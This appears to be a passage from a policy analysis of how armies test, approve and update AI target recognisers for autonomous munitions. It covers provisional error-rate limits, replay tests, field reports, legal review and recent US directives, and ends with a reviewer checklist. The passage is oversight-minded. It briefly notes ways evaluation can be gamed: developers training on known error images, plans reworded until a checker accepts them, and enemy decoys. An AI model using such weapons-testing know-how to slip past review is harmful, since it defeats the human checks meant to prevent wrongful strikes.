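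Under the Department of Defense's directive, officials must verify before fielding a weapon that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also requires further testing of any change made after the weapon's first operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. It calls for automated tools whenever feasible but sets no time limit for reprogramming or retesting.

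Provisional limits are a compromise. Testers replay recordings from earlier trials through the new recogniser, which might take a night, and then fly a short series of new passes over tanks with tyres and over lorries. After 60 error-free passes over each, they could claim that each error rate is below about 5%, compared with 1% for a permanent entry. A senior official might accept this for 21 days, but only in valleys without civilians. The expiry date should be in the envelope file, so that the limit lapses even if the unit has lost its connection to headquarters.

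The replay tests only whether the update has damaged old abilities, because the recordings contain no tyres. It also becomes less useful if developers learn which pictures cause errors and train on them. Testers should keep the recordings to themselves, report only totals and keep adding new recordings, much as the Department of Defense's manual requires for its independent test data.

The larger danger is routine renewal. If officials extend a 21-day limit 17 times without new trials, the army will have used it for about a year on evidence that justified three weeks. Each renewal should therefore require new trial results. American law offers a model for keeping such exceptions visible. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the autonomous weapons directive, and must give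 its rationale, the weapon involved and its expected duration. The waiver policy is part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Officials could record the same three details for each provisional limit.

Field data can change a limit faster still, but mostly by narrowing it. Suppose a reconnaissance drone confirms that 20 vehicles in the munition's view were lorries, but the recogniser had labelled three of them as armoured vehicles. If the true error rate were 1%, three or more such errors would occur only about once in 1,000 times. The army would have good reason to narrow the limit that day, unless the three lorries were so alike that the errors should count as one. If the recogniser had labelled all 20 correctly, the data would support only the claim that the error rate is below 14%, which is far too weak to justify widening the limit.

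Videos of failures, like those Ukrainian units send, are even more one-sided because they do not show how many lorries the recogniser labelled correctly. Three failures are alarming among 20 lorries but not among 2,000. Planners also choose where to fly, so field data come mostly from conditions they already trust. An enemy who learned that a few reports of failure could ground the weapon might use decoys to cause some.

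| Method | Speed | Best use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retest | Weeks or months | Permanent limits, new cameras and new target classes | The results describe an old recogniser or an old enemy |
| Provisional limit | Days | A retrained recogniser | Routine renewal without new evidence |
| Field data | Hours or days | Narrowing a limit after errors | Incomplete or misleading reports |

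An army could combine them by narrowing limits immediately after credible reports, giving each new recogniser provisional limits, and fully retesting every third version. With the invented figures above, the testers would finish each full retest a week before the next one was due to start.

### Proposals for faster approval

A new recogniser may also need approval from lawyers and senior officials. Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion becomes invalid and a central office has to write a new one. The Lieber Institute article warns that this office cannot keep up with frontline changes. The article suggests that unit lawyers could carry out the first review, theatre headquarters could approve some changes, or a central board could fast-track urgent cases. It also calls for the army to define when retraining against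 new enemy tactics requires a new review.

An envelope file could help with that definition. Theatre lawyers might approve any retrained recogniser that keeps the same target classes, stays within the same limits and passes the replay test, and send everything else to the central office. This would save time only if testing kept pace with the lawyers' review.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development instead of beginning when the weapon is ready. They point out that the legal review, the senior policy review and technical testing all draw on the same evidence. However, the advisers would help only at a firm's discretion, and a firm may not ask about results it would rather not discuss. Someone who did not help design the weapon should still make the final judgement.

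The US government is pushing for speed. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued guidance in November 2026 to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11, the White House promises both faster adoption of AI and assurance that fielded systems are robust and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego fears that faster adoption will undermine that assurance. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new directive compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. His concern is reasonable, because a 1% limit needs the same number of trials even when the deadline is shorter.

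Rules for approving military software changed on 8 September with *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It treats testing as continuous instead of as a final check. Programmes must produce machine-readable evidence of what their software contains and how they built it, and testers must accept automated results that are validated and realistic enough. Programmes must also address recovery mechanisms such as rollback, which returns software to an earlier version. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, highlights the rule that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

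These rules would suit the planning software, because testers can automate the boundary plans and run them after every change. They help less with the limits. Under a continuous authorisation, an organisation may release updates without separate approval for each one. The Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria* explains that this status depends on the organisation's processes, its teams' skills and its software platform. None of these shows whether a recogniser can tell a lorry from a tank in snow. Staff may also treat the envelope file as data and change it with less scrutiny than code. Changing one number from 10 to 1 could do as much damage as a serious bug, so the army should class every change to the file as safety-critical.

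### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer might be a parliamentary auditor, an allied buyer or a military lawyer from another command. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* advises developers that the evidence for a legal review lies in the weapon's architecture, training-data decisions and test results, and that a well-organised file speeds up the review. Because the developer also chooses what goes into that file, the reviewer should ask for material that could count against the weapon.

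| Evidence | What would raise doubts |
|---|---|
| Test report behind each limit, with the number of independent trials | Percentages without counts, or hundreds of frames from a few flights |
| Records of the recogniser's training data, intended uses and known weaknesses | Developers had access to the test pictures |
| History of the envelope file, with names and reasons | Limits that widened without new trials |
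| Results for boundary plans, corrupted files and real planners | Only plans that should pass |
| Numbers behind the false-refusal and missed-breach rates | A single accuracy figure |
| Refused plans and later versions of them | Many plans that changed only in their description of the ground |
| Override records | Outcomes left blank |
| Provisional limits and their renewals | Repeated extensions with the same evidence |
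| A timed return to the previous recogniser and envelope file | The old recogniser runs with the new file |

The reviewer should visit a unit rather than rely on documents alone, because the unit may be using a different version of the software from the one in the report. During the visit, the reviewer should confirm which versions are installed and submit about 20 plans that neither the maker nor the army has seen. At least one should be for snow at dusk, and another should leave the terrain blank.
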